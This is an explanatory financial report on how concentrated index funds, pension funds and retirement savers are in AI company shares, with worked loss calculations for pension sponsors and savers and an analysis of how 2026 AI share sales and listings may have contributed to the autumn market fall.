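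Adding smaller companies to an index fund does little to reduce its dependence on the largest ones. The MSCI World IMI has almost ten times as many companies as MSCI's large-company index, yet Apple's weight falls only from 6.59% to 5.06%, because the additional companies make up less than a quarter of the total value. Adding other countries reduces the dependence more, and broad world funds are cheap. But the S&P 500 accounts for around half of the value of the world's shares, according to the Bank of England, and AI companies account for around half of the S&P 500. A fund that held the whole world's shares would therefore have about a quarter of its money in American AI companies, before counting any in Asia.

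The dot-com crash is another reason not to rely on wider indexes alone. MSCI World fell further than the S&P 500 between 2000 and 2002, because technology and telecoms shares were overpriced in Europe and Japan too.

### Legal limits on a fund's largest holdings

US law restricts funds that call themselves diversified, though it does not require every fund to be diversified. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, a diversified fund may put at most a quarter of its assets into holdings that each exceed 5% of the fund. With the other three-quarters, it may own no more than 10% of any company's voting shares.

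In September, Apple, Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft each made up more than 5% of the S&P 500 fund and together made up 25.8%, just over the 25% limit. The fund does not have to sell shares when rising prices push it over the limit, because the law applies the test when a fund buys, but new purchases could still cause a breach. In 2019, SEC staff said they would not object if an index fund went over the limit to follow its index, as long as it told investors.

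A separate tax rule is harder to get around. To avoid corporate tax on its profits, a US fund must ensure that companies each making up more than 5% of its assets together make up less than half, and that no single company exceeds a quarter. The S&P 500 is far from the 50% limit, but the Nasdaq-100 came close to it in 2023. That July, Nasdaq cut the weights of the index's largest companies outside the normal schedule, which let funds tracking it reduce their holdings in those companies and still match the index.

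Most European funds for ordinary savers follow rules known as UCITS. A fund may hold up to 10% of its assets in one company, and its holdings above 5% may total no more than 40%. An index fund may hold up to 20% in any one company and, in exceptional market conditions, up to 35% in a single company. At September's weights, even an actively managed European fund could copy the S&P 500 without breaking the stricter limits that apply to it.

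American and European rules both focus on individual companies. A fund with 5% in each of 20 AI companies would pass every test described here, but would lose half its value if AI shares fell by half.

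## What pension funds and retirement savers hold, and who bears their losses

Pension funds usually own bonds, property and private companies as well as shares, so AI companies make up a smaller part of their assets than of the S&P 500. The most detailed estimate covers US state and local funds, which pay pensions to teachers, police officers and other public employees. The Equable Institute, a nonprofit that studies public pensions, estimated in November 2026 that these funds held between $578.1 billion and $706.6 billion in AI-related companies on 30 June. That was 9% to 11% of their $6.42 trillion in assets (John, 2026, *Public pensions have $578 billion riding on AI stocks*).

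### How Equable counted

Equable began with Form 13F, a quarterly report in which large US investors list their shares for the SEC. According to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*, it read the filings of the 25 largest public funds and, for those that don't file the form, projected AI holdings from annual lists of shares. Ehsan (2026) sets out the three parts of the upper estimate in *State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion*.

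| Part of the upper estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shares that 24 of the 25 largest funds reported | about $396 billion |
| Shares that funds did not report in detail | about $180 billion |
| Private companies and corporate debt | about $130 billion |

The first two parts add up to almost exactly the lower estimate, so the gap between the two estimates comes from private companies and debt. Nearly a third of even the lower estimate is a projection.

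Equable tracked 51 companies but did not define what makes a company AI-related. About 85% of the money was in 15 of them: Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Broadcom, Micron, AMD, Intel, Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA and SpaceX. The first seven alone accounted for 63.3%. Apple, whose place on an AI list is debatable, was the second-largest holding, at $42.5 billion. Without Apple, the lower estimate drops to $536 billion, or 8.3% of assets.

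Other choices make the count too low. Form 13F covers only shares that trade in the United States, so it misses suppliers such as Samsung. Some public funds also "don't have good regular reporting on where their public equities are", as Anthony Randazzo, Equable's executive director, said in Royal's *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?* (2026).

It is still unclear how much Nvidia stock public pension funds hold. Equable identified $47.3 billion of it, or 0.7% of all public pension assets. The Reason Foundation, a think tank, estimates that Nvidia makes up about 2.5% of the average fund. The estimates may differ partly because Equable could not trace some shares to a company, and partly because an average across funds counts small funds as much as large ones.

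Some funds have much more in AI companies than the national figure suggests. The table uses Equable's numbers for 30 June, as reported in Chief Investment Officer, and adds what each fund would lose if those holdings halved in value.

| Fund | AI holdings | Part of the fund's assets | Loss if they halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado PERA | $14.3 billion | 18.7% | $7.2 billion |
| Minnesota SBI | $18.6 billion | 17.4% | $9.3 billion |
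| New York City funds | $42.5 billion | 14.8% | $21.3 billion |
| Florida SBA | $26.3 billion | 11.1% | $13.2 billion |
| CalSTRS (California teachers) | $46.2 billion | 11.0% | $23.1 billion |
| CalPERS (California public employees) | $65.2 billion | 10.4% | $32.6 billion |

Many of these funds follow indexes, so their AI holdings grew as the shares rose, though few of the funds set out to bet on AI. In *The Same Bet, A Thousand Times*, Randazzo argues that the strategy behind the funds' recent recovery has left the largest funds concentrated in the same investments.

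### Private savers, Britain and Denmark

AI companies make up 9% to 11% of public pension funds' assets. At the same share, Americans' $14 trillion in private-sector retirement assets would include $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion in AI companies. The true figure is probably higher, because many 401(k) accounts hold mostly shares. A saver with 60% in an S&P 500 fund and the rest in bonds has about 30% in AI companies, based on the Bank of England's list of them.

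Most British defined-contribution savers stay in their scheme's default fund. American AI companies make up about a quarter of the value of the world's shares, so a default fund with 80% of its money in a world share index would have about 20% in those companies. For a scheme the size of the People's Pension, which manages roughly £45 billion, that would be about £9 billion. British defined-benefit schemes hold mainly bonds, so a fall in share prices would hurt them less.

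The Danish pension fund PKA manages about 500 billion kroner for nurses, midwives, social workers and other health and social care staff. After Anthropic's first day of trading, PKA's stake in the company was worth over 2 billion kroner more than it had paid, according to B.T.'s *Anthropics børsdebut udløser milliardgevinst til pensionskasse* (2026). The stake was therefore at least 0.4% of the fund, several times Anthropic's initial weight in an index fund for the whole US market.

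### How a loss reaches taxpayers and public workers

A defined-benefit fund compares its assets with its liabilities, the estimated cost today of the pensions it has promised. Suppose a fund has assets of $80 billion and liabilities of $100 billion, so that it is 80% funded. It keeps 40% of its assets in shares, and a third of those are in AI companies, close to the 35.1% that Equable found in the shares public funds reported. If the AI shares then halve:

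*loss = $80 billion × 40% × ⅓ × 50% = $5.3 billion*

Assets fall by less than 7%, to $74.7 billion, and the funding ratio drops to 74.7%. But the shortfall, which the sponsor has to fill, grows by 27%, from $20 billion to $25.3 billion.

The sponsor does not pay at once. It usually spreads the cost over many years and pays interest at the return the fund expects to earn, because the missing money would have been earning that return. The calculation is the same as for a mortgage:

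*yearly payment = loss × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)*

Here *r* is the expected return and *n* the number of years. US public funds aim for 6.9% on average, according to Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026).

| Repayment period | Extra contribution each year | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $756 million | $7.6 billion |
| 20 years | $500 million | $10.0 billion |
| 30 years | $425 million | $12.8 billion |

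Many US funds also phase a loss into their official accounts over about five years. With a 20-year repayment period, annual contributions would then rise by about $100 million each year until they were $500 million higher, and the last payment would come in year 24. If the shares recovered in the meantime, the gain would enter the accounts just as gradually and bring contributions back down.

For a sponsor with a payroll of $10 billion, $500 million is another 5% of pay. Public employers already contribute 31.83% of payroll on average, the highest on record.

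Nationally, the damage would be serious, but public pension funds have been worse funded before. Equable Institute expected them to be 85.0% funded in 2026, with a shortfall of $1.13 trillion. If their $578 billion in AI shares halved in value and nothing else changed, the shortfall would grow by $289 billion. The funding ratio would fall to about 81.2%, its level at the end of 2025, wiping out a year of improvement. In 2020, the ratio was 71.1%.

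Randazzo told John that the burden would fall first on taxpayers and on public services such as schools, because governments would raise more money or spend less on other things. Public employees could lose later, through smaller pensions for future service or missed cost-of-living increases. A company that sponsors a pension has to cover the losses from its profits, so its shareholders bear them. If the company goes bankrupt, the US or British pension insurance fund takes over, though it doesn't always pay the full pension.

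### A 30-year-old and a 64-year-old

With a defined-contribution pension, the loss appears in the saver's account the same day. Many savers hold target-date funds, which move from shares into bonds as retirement approaches. The pension pots and contributions in this table are invented, and a third of the shares are again in AI companies.

| | 30-year-old | 64-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Pot | $20,000 | $400,000 |
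| Part in shares | 90% | 45% |
| Part in AI companies | 30% | 15% |
| Loss if AI shares halve | $3,000 (15%) | $30,000 (7.5%) |
| Yearly contribution | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Contributions needed to replace the loss | 6 months | 2½ years |

The older saver's percentage loss is half the younger saver's, but the dollar loss is ten times as large, and the older saver has perhaps a year of work left. Drawing 4% of the older saver's pot each year in retirement would provide $14,800 a year instead of $16,000.

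The younger saver can gain from the fall if the shares recover. The next year, $1,800 of their new contributions buys AI shares at half the old price. If the price returns to its old level a decade later, those shares are worth $3,600 and the original $3,000 loss has been recovered. But some AI companies may never recover, and having a long time until retirement doesn't help with losses on those.

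A retiree who lives on the pot may have to sell before any recovery. After the fall, the 64-year-old's AI holding is worth $30,000 instead of $60,000. Selling a third of it raises $10,000, and the retiree permanently loses the other $10,000 those shares were once worth. The target-date design reduces this danger because the retiree can spend the bonds first. The fall also cuts shares from 45% of the pot to about 41%, so the fund would buy $16,500 of shares across the market to return them to 45%.

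Anyone who chose their own investments could be much worse off. A 64-year-old with $400,000, all in an S&P 500 fund, would lose about $100,000 if the companies the Bank of England counts as AI companies fell by half. A teacher of the same age with a defined-benefit pension would normally lose nothing when the shares fell, and taxpayers and younger colleagues would cover the pension fund's losses over the next two decades.

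### Pension funds as early investors

Some early investors in AI companies were pension funds. The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests for Canada's national pension plan, put $50 million into Anthropic in September 2025. It paid about $14.10 a share, adjusted for a later split, when the company was worth $183 billion. If the board still held all of its shares, they were worth $294 million at the offer price, according to *Anthropic’s record IPO sets up a windfall for Canadian pension funds* (McIntyre, 2026). At the 3 December price, they would be worth about $429 million.

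Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan bought shares in the same funding round but has not disclosed how many. PKA first invested a few million kroner two or three years ago and gradually raised the total to hundreds of millions. At the first day's closing price, its gain was more than 5,400 kroner for each of its 370,000 members.

Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest US public plans also stood to gain from the listing. Pension funds often own such companies through venture funds, whose managers typically keep about a fifth of the profit. Suppose a pension fund has a 5% share of a venture fund that bought $100 million of Anthropic stock, now worth $1 billion. The managers take $180 million of the $900 million profit, and the pension fund gets 5% of the rest, or $36 million.

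SpaceX's place among Equable's 15 main companies also suggests that some funds owned its shares before the listing or bought heavily right after it. On 30 June the company had been listed for 18 days, and its small float made up less than 0.2% of the US market, so index purchases alone would probably not have put it on that list.

These gains are small next to what the same funds have invested in older AI companies. The Canadian board's profit at the offer price was $244 million, which would cover less than 5% of the $5.3 billion loss in the earlier example. Much of that profit is also only on paper until lock-ups end, and it would shrink in the same fall in share prices.

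The gains from early stakes also go to different people from those who hold index funds. A defined-benefit fund's early stake helps its sponsor and taxpayers, while most 401(k) savers could not buy Anthropic before November. If the shares turn out to have been overpriced, some of the money those savers lose will have gone to other people's pension funds.

### One spending boom in several asset classes

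A pension fund spreads its money over shares, bonds, property and private investments so that they don't all fall together. AI weakens that protection because some investments of each kind now depend on the same data-centre spending. If Microsoft or Amazon sharply cut its spending plans, the losses would go well beyond Nvidia's shares. A start-up that rents out computing might default on a private loan, and the owner of a half-built data centre might lose its tenant. Investors would also demand higher interest on the bonds that fund the spending, which would lower the price of existing ones.

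*如何回避AI？* (赵颖, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a Bloomberg report, cites the investment firm Apollo as saying that AI-related borrowers issued nearly half of this year's investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. It also reports that AI companies received 87% of venture funding. Even investors who move into emerging markets are exposed to AI, because three chip makers make up more than a quarter of the main index.

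According to Benham and MacLellan in *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question*, most public plans that have reviewed their AI exposure looked only at their listed shares. Their employer, Meketa, advises pension funds and could profit from wider reviews, but leaving out other assets matters. The table applies a wider review to the $80 billion fund from the earlier example. All the falls are assumptions, as are the amounts in AI for every asset except shares.

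| Asset | Total | Part in AI | Fall in the AI part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed shares | $32 billion | $10.7 billion | 50% | $5.33 billion |
| Bonds | $20 billion | $1.0 billion | 10% | $0.10 billion |
| Private equity and venture funds | $12 billion | $1.8 billion | 50% | $0.90 billion |
| Private credit | $6 billion | $0.6 billion | 25% | $0.15 billion |
| Property and infrastructure | $10 billion | $1.0 billion | 30% | $0.30 billion |
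| All | $80 billion | $15.1 billion | 45% | $6.78 billion |

With the hidden holdings included, the fund has almost 19% of its assets in AI instead of 13%, its loss is about a quarter larger, and its funding ratio falls to 73.2% instead of 74.7%. Most of the loss still comes from shares, since lenders have a claim on a company's money before its shareholders do. Alphabet, for example, has $130 billion of debt and a market value of about $4 trillion, so its shares could halve and its bondholders would still face little risk. A young company that borrows to build data centres doesn't have that much equity to protect its lenders.

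Some of the loss would also show up late, because funds value private holdings less often than listed shares. A fund could report 74.7% at first and discover the rest of the loss months later.

Estimates of a pension fund's exposure to AI depend heavily on the method. The pension fund for Los Angeles County employees reviewed all its investments this year, checking individual holdings and using data from MSCI. It concluded that between 8% and 19% of its assets were related to AI. A range that wide makes it hard for a fund to decide how much to sell.

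### What funds and regulators have done

Several large funds hold a smaller proportion of US shares than world indexes do. Calum Kapoor and Emma Dunkley reported in the Financial Times on 5 October that these included Australian Retirement Trust, with about $260 billion, the Canadian fund La Caisse, with $388 billion, and the People's Pension. According to 金融界's *全球超级养老金集体减配美股* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the article, the funds worry that a world index, which should spread risk over countries and industries, increasingly depends on one group of companies, though they mostly don't reject AI as an investment. *Pensions cut US equities over AI concentration risk* (Tapper, 2026) quotes Dan Mikulskis of the People's Pension: "Indices are not as diversified as they have been in the past."

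Holding slightly less in US shares gives a pension fund limited protection against a fall in AI shares. If half of a fund's US holding is in AI companies, cutting that holding from 50% to 45% of its shares reduces its AI holding from 25% to 22.5%, provided it buys no AI shares elsewhere. If AI shares then halved in value, that would reduce the value of the fund's shares by 11.3% instead of 12.5%.

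Florida's state fund instead moved $3.4 billion, about 1.5% of the fund, from shares into bonds at the end of October because of its exposure to a few AI and technology companies. Chris Spencer, who runs the fund, called the sale "aptly timed", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Florida’s pension sells $3.4B of stocks over AI concentration fears*. The S&P 500 fell by 3.1% in November, so if the shares it sold did the same and the bonds held their value, the fund avoided a loss of about $105 million, less than 0.05% of its $233 billion. CalPERS made a larger change to one holding, reducing its Nvidia shares from about 76.4 million at the end of 2025 to 46.1 million by June, before the autumn fall.

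Monte Tarbox, chief investment officer of New York City's pension system, turned down a private equity fund because it had too much in AI. He said that almost every fund the system commits money to adds to its AI exposure.

A wider survey suggests that many funds are moving in the same direction. Between May and September, the research firm Create-Research surveyed 167 pension plans with €4.7 trillion in assets. *全球养老金巨头，加速撤离美国资产* (华尔街见闻, 2026) reports that about three-quarters had moved up to 10% of their assets out of the United States. "Up to 10%" could mean a very small shift, though, and the funds also cited US government policy and debt. Amundi, the European fund manager that published the survey with Create-Research, has an interest in money moving to Europe.

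Actual holdings have changed less. 赵颖 reports that the analytics firm Markov Processes International examined about 50 large pension funds and found that, on average, their exposure to AI was close to what it would expect. CalPERS was an exception. Its exposure exceeded the expected level by a growing amount, mainly because of its investments in large private companies. Its cut in Nvidia shares therefore doesn't mean that it has turned away from AI as a whole.

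Britain's Pensions Regulator published guidance on AI concentration on 22 October, the date Professional Pensions gives in *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026). It expects trustees to do five things, which Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios* lists:

- add up direct and indirect AI exposure across all types of asset
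- test the portfolio against severe but plausible market conditions
- check whether diversification would still work if assets began to fall together
- question advisers and managers about how market developments could affect the scheme
- take action in proportion to the scheme's circumstances

None of these steps limits how much a scheme may hold, so a fund with a young workforce and one that mostly pays retirees can reach different decisions. Trustees can also follow the guidance without changing anything. In the United States, Randazzo wants every public fund to audit its AI exposure and publish the result, which would at least replace the projections in Equable's count with reported figures.

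### The case against cutting back

Funds that sold AI shares early have missed out on gains. A Bloomberg Intelligence index of AI-related shares beat the market by 11 percentage points a year over roughly the past two years. Kari Vatanen of Elo, a Finnish pension insurer with €36 billion, acknowledged that limiting AI holdings to stay diversified could hurt returns if AI shares kept leading the market for several more years.

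Suppose AI shares return 18% a year and everything else 7%, until the AI shares suddenly halve.

| Years before the fall | $100 in AI shares, after the fall | $100 in everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $70 | $114 |
| 4 | $97 | $131 |
| 7 | $159 | $161 |
| 10 | $262 | $197 |

If AI shares beat the market by 11 points a year until they fall, as the table assumes, a fund that sells them today comes out ahead only if the fall comes within about seven years. Few shares beat the market by that much for that long, so the assumption favours holding AI shares. If they beat it by only 3 points a year, a fund that kept them would need about 25 years to make up for the fall. But even if selling proves right in the end, the fund may first have to explain several years of poor returns to members or politicians, and it might give up and buy the shares back just before the fall.

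Rules can add to that pressure. Australia's regulator tests each large retirement fund against index benchmarks over ten years, and a fund that fails twice in a row may not accept new members. Australian Retirement Trust therefore risks doing worse on the test when it holds less in US shares than the index.

Underfunded plans have another reason to keep their shares. A plan that is 80% funded can't close the gap by holding bonds that pay less than its 6.9% target. If it switched to them, its sponsor would certainly have to contribute more to avoid a loss that might never happen. Randazzo told Ehsan that a good outcome for AI could do a lot to stabilise public pensions, but he sees no obvious strategy that would protect the funds from a long AI downturn.

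A saver's age matters more than any single forecast in deciding how much AI stock to hold. The 30-year-old in the earlier example can wait out a fall and could miss decades of growth by selling. The 64-year-old has little time to benefit from further gains, and a target-date fund has already cut that saver's AI holding to half the younger saver's, without anyone having to decide whether AI is a bubble.

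## How new listings could bring prices down

The pension examples assume a fall in AI shares, and a large listing could help cause one. It could draw money out of other AI shares, reveal weak profits, make a developer's computing budget depend on its share price, or fail and lower what investors will pay for similar companies. AI shares dropped sharply in autumn 2026, around the time Anthropic listed, so these possibilities can be compared with one real fall.

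### Buyers have to find the money

Investors pay for new shares with cash, new savings or the proceeds of selling something else. A manager who wants to keep half of a fund in AI companies and buys $1 billion of Anthropic shares will probably sell $1 billion of Nvidia, Microsoft and similar shares. If many managers do this at once, those shares fall until other investors find them cheap enough to buy. The Irish Times' *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026) warned on 10 October that too much stock could come to market.

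Three companies account for most of the AI shares sold on or alongside the stock market in 2026.

| Sale | Amount |
|---|---|
| SpaceX, listing in June | $86.3 billion |
| Alphabet, public offerings in June | $40.0 billion |
| Alphabet, private sale to Berkshire Hathaway in June | $10.0 billion |
| Alphabet, further sales in the third quarter | $12.4 billion |
| Anthropic, listing in November | $93.5 billion |
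| Anthropic, private placement in November | $26.0 billion |
| Total | $268.2 billion |

Alphabet's stock sale grew from almost $85 billion, the figure news reports often give, to $90 billion when the banks used their options to buy more, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). Only $50 billion of that was sold in June. The other $40 billion is a programme of gradual sales. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). If that all came from the programme and Alphabet completes it, the total in the table will reach about $296 billion.

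Alphabet (2026) said the money raised in June would pay for AI computing, among other things. It expected to use about $30 billion from the gradual share sales to cover taxes on shares it gives its employees. Those sales help fund data centres indirectly, by leaving Alphabet with more cash to spend on them. Investors have to buy the shares however Alphabet uses the money.

Private investors had already put $122 billion into OpenAI in a round it reported in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and $95 billion into Anthropic in two rounds before it listed.

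Companies also return money to investors by buying their own shares. S&P 500 companies spent $942.5 billion on buybacks in 2024, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices, three and a half times the total in the table. US exchange-traded funds took in about $1.1 trillion that year, according to the Investment Company Institute, although part of this came out of mutual funds. Both figures predate the large AI share sales, and buybacks may shrink as technology companies spend more on data centres. Alphabet bought back about $62 billion of its shares in 2024. If it stopped entirely, the fall in demand for shares would be as large as the supply its share sales have added.

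Still, $268 billion is only about 0.4% of the US market's float of roughly $70 trillion. If each dollar of new shares lowers the market's value by $5, as Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier of 5 implies, a year of record sales would lower share prices by 1.9%, before counting any buybacks. This is a rough upper limit.

The money raised also stays in the financial system. If Anthropic puts its proceeds into short-term government bonds until it needs them, the sellers of those bonds receive cash they can use to buy shares. Investors as a group end up with slightly more shares and slightly fewer safe assets, and share prices only have to fall far enough for investors to want to hold that mix.

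### What heavy share sales have predicted

Even if new shares don't push prices down much, heavy selling by companies may be a sign that prices are too high. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler (2000), in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns*, tested this on US data from 1928 to 1997. For each year they calculated:

*equity share = new shares issued ÷ (new shares issued + new debt issued)*

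The market tended to do badly in the year after a high equity share (the proportion of newly issued stock and debt that is stock), and sometimes the measure predicted an outright loss. Baker and Wurgler argued that this happens because companies prefer to sell shares when shares are expensive and to borrow when shares are cheap.

Alexander Butler, Gustavo Grullon and James Weston disputed this in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?* (2005), arguing that the pattern can appear even if companies cannot predict prices. Suppose companies sell more shares as prices rise, with one offering when the market stands at 100, two at 110 and four at 120. If the market then drops back to 100, four of the seven offerings will have come just before the fall, even though no company predicted it.

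In *Predicting Returns with Managerial Decision Variables*, Baker, Ryan Taliaferro and Wurgler (2006) replied by simulating markets with this bias. They found it much too small to explain the original result. That answers the statistical objection, but the link remains uncertain because 70 years of data contain only a few major peaks.

The measure may also miss a boom like the present one, because AI companies are borrowing heavily too. In the third quarter Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, so equity made up only 30% of the total. Share sales can therefore reach a record while the equity share remains unremarkable. The AI case is closer to what Greenwood and colleagues studied. They found that heavy issuance within a booming industry often came before a crash.

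### What accounts and short sellers reveal

One disappointing quarterly report can lower a listed company's share price within minutes. Alphabet's results on 28 October are an example, though the company has been listed for over 20 years. Its revenue was 0.3% below forecasts, but it earned $2.12 a share when analysts had expected about $3.01, according to *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026). The shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading, cutting Alphabet's market value by roughly $400 billion.

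Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its investments in other companies, which reduced its earnings by 55 cents a share. The Chinese-language report *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (凤凰网, 2026) links this loss to stakes in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic, which had helped produce a $99 billion gain a quarter earlier. Once a company lists, its investors can see each day what their stake is worth, and a fall in its share price soon reduces their reported profits. Even without the loss, Alphabet would have earned only $2.67 a share, so its stakes do not fully explain the disappointing result.

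Short sellers add to the downward pressure on prices because they profit from finding weaknesses in the accounts that other investors have missed. At first, a small float limits how much they can short.

Disclosure can also make a fall smaller by making it happen sooner. Suppose a company's shares become overpriced by another 20% each year, compounded, until its true results come out. If that happens after one year, the price has to fall by 17%. After four years, it has to fall by 52%, and many more people will have bought at the inflated price. Short sellers also soften the fall because they have to buy shares back to close their bets, often while others are selling.

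Bad news about a company can reach the market even if the company stays private. According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years after The Wall Street Journal reported on 4 December that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. Shares in the data-centre companies CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN also fell. A leak gives investors one alarming figure without the rest of the accounts, which could make them more nervous than a regular report would.

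### When a lower share price cuts computing budgets

AI developers need outside money to pay for computing, and a lower share price makes that money more expensive. For a company that sells new shares at the market price:

*new shares ÷ existing shares = money needed ÷ market value*

To raise the $45 billion it needs at a value of $1.25 trillion, a company with OpenAI's figures has to increase its number of shares by 3.6%. If its value halves, the increase is 7.2%, which owners would dislike but could accept. If its value falls by 90%, the increase is 36%, and the company will probably cut its spending instead.

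A cut in spending would reduce the revenue of companies that sell chips and computing. Their shares would then fall, and they would have less money to invest, including in the developers that buy from them. Several have already made such investments. The table lists the documented deals with Anthropic in 2026.

| Date | Investors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February | Nvidia and Microsoft, among others | Part of a $30 billion round |
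| May | Amazon | $5 billion |
| May | Other hyperscalers | $10 billion |
| November | AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC | $26 billion |

Nvidia and Microsoft took part in Anthropic's February round (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value*, 2026). The May figures come from Quartz (2026). Amazon is also Anthropic's main cloud provider (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Raises $65 Billion at Nearly $1 Trillion Valuation*).

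The loop between suppliers and developers would enlarge any cut in spending. If suppliers reduce their investments by a fraction *r* of the revenue they lose, and developers spend a fraction *s* of their funding on those suppliers, then:

*total cut = first cut ÷ (1 − r × s)*

If developers spend 80% of their funding on suppliers, and suppliers reduce their investments in them by 20 cents for each dollar of lost revenue, an initial funding cut of $10 billion grows to $11.9 billion. At 50 cents, it grows to $16.7 billion. The formula leaves out other investors, who might also pull back after seeing suppliers do so.

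Known investments in Anthropic by its suppliers total at least $41 billion, about a fifth of the $212.5 billion it raised in 2026. The rest came mainly from investors who don't sell it chips or computing. Its customers also now pay it $17 billion a quarter.

A listing can also make a developer less dependent on its share price for a while. Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised $119.5 billion in November, and its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said this put the company in a strong position, as Dina reported in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026). A company with that much cash can keep paying its suppliers through a year or two of poor markets. Its long computing contracts also make it hard to cut spending quickly, which protects suppliers at first but could leave them with a bigger loss if Anthropic became unable to pay.

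Large, profitable suppliers can cope with lower share prices more easily than developers can, though they too now need outside money. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash from its operations. In June, Berkshire Hathaway bought Alphabet Class A shares at $351.81 each, and after the October results they traded at about $291. At the lower price, Alphabet would have to sell around 95 million shares instead of 78 million to raise the remaining $27.6 billion of its gradual share sales. The extra 17 million shares would equal about 0.1% of the roughly 12 billion outstanding.

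### When an offering fails

Investors value a young company by comparing it with similar ones. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The same multiple would value OpenAI, with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion, at $1.1 trillion. If Anthropic had found buyers only at $60 a share, its multiple would have been about 16, which would have valued OpenAI at $800 billion. Although nothing had changed at OpenAI, its backers would have had to consider writing down their stakes.

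The effect could also reach suppliers. On the day Anthropic's shares began to trade, the investment newsletter *Anthropic IPO* (Lango, 2026) described the offering as a test of AI financing, with Broadcom, Google and AMD among the companies affected. *Stock market sell-off deepens as Anthropic slides* (Watkins, 2026) reported that shares along the supply chain had moved on even minor news about the deal's size or price. Investors evidently thought they could learn something from the offering about future orders for chips and computing.

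WeWork, which rents out office space, shows how badly a failed listing can hurt a company. It withdrew its offering in September 2019, after investors balked at a price near its last private valuation of $47 billion. SoftBank, its biggest backer, rescued it a month later in a deal that valued it at about $8 billion. But the US stock market kept rising for the rest of the year, because few listed companies depended on WeWork. Far more listed companies depend on spending by Anthropic and OpenAI.

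When an offering fails, the unsold shares don't compete with other AI shares for investors' money. Companies also often withdraw offerings because the market has already fallen, so a withdrawal just before a crash may be a symptom of the trouble rather than its cause.

Neither of the 2026 listings failed, though Anthropic's shares traded as low as $83.05 on their second day, five cents above the offer price. OpenAI, now the company to watch, has enough cash to postpone its listing if prices are low, but investors could see a long delay as bad news too.

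### The fall of autumn 2026

Nvidia's shares closed at a record $239.24 on 6 October and at $125.53 on 20 November, according to *'There is no escaping'* (John, 2026). That 47.5% fall confirms the 47% in Fortune's account. Separate price data in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) show the same fall, and how far the wider market fell.

| | 6 October to 20 November | 20 November alone |
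|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −47.5% | −14% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −17.9% | −5.3% |
| S&P 500 | −11.6% | −3.7% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | n/a | −10.7% |
| Anthropic | n/a | −8.5% |

A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund lost about $11,600 in those six and a half weeks. Nvidia accounted for roughly $3,500 of that loss, based on its September weight in the index. Nvidia's market value fell by more than $2.5 trillion.

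The fall spread beyond the United States. On 20 November, SoftBank dropped 14.5%, TSMC lost about 6%, and Britain's FTSE 100 reached a five-month low, according to Dina. In the United States, the Nasdaq and the Dow Jones index had their worst week since March 2020, according to the Chinese-language *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发，AI交易雪崩，纳指跌超5%！发生了什么？* (华尔街见闻, 2026).

Commentators named many causes at the time:

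- doubts about whether spending on data centres would pay off
- the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November over an undisclosed affair
- a report that the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting
- tighter credit and the prospect of higher US interest rates
- midterm elections in which voters backed limits on new data centres
- investors abandoning trades that too many of them had made

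Higher interest rates alone could have lowered share prices considerably. In the steady-growth formula, with 4% growth, raising the discount rate from 8% to 8.5% lowers a company's value by 11%, almost as much as the S&P 500 lost. On 2 December the ten-year US government bond yielded 5.08%, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

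### Whether Anthropic's listing played a part

Some market professionals blamed the listing at least partly. Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide, told Bomey that it "quickly turned into a sentiment inflection point" and dragged other AI companies down. But Almazora wrote in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (2026) that investors had expected the listing to revive AI shares. 华尔街见闻 reported that Chuck Carlson, who runs Horizon Investment Services, had thought it might clear the air but said it had not.

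Nvidia's share price is evidence against a large role for new listings. A 14% drop to $125.53 implies that the shares closed at about $146 on 19 November, the day Anthropic began to trade. More than four-fifths of Nvidia's loss therefore came before Anthropic's first full day of trading.

The timing fits the S&P 500's fall better. The index lost 8.6% in the week of the listing, about three-quarters of its total decline. It fell around 5% between Monday and Thursday, when investors were preparing to pay for their Anthropic shares. But even with a multiplier of 5, the $119.5 billion would have lowered US share prices by only about 0.9%, a tenth of the week's fall. Investors may have reacted to the listing in other ways, and the report of the SEC investigation came out the same week.

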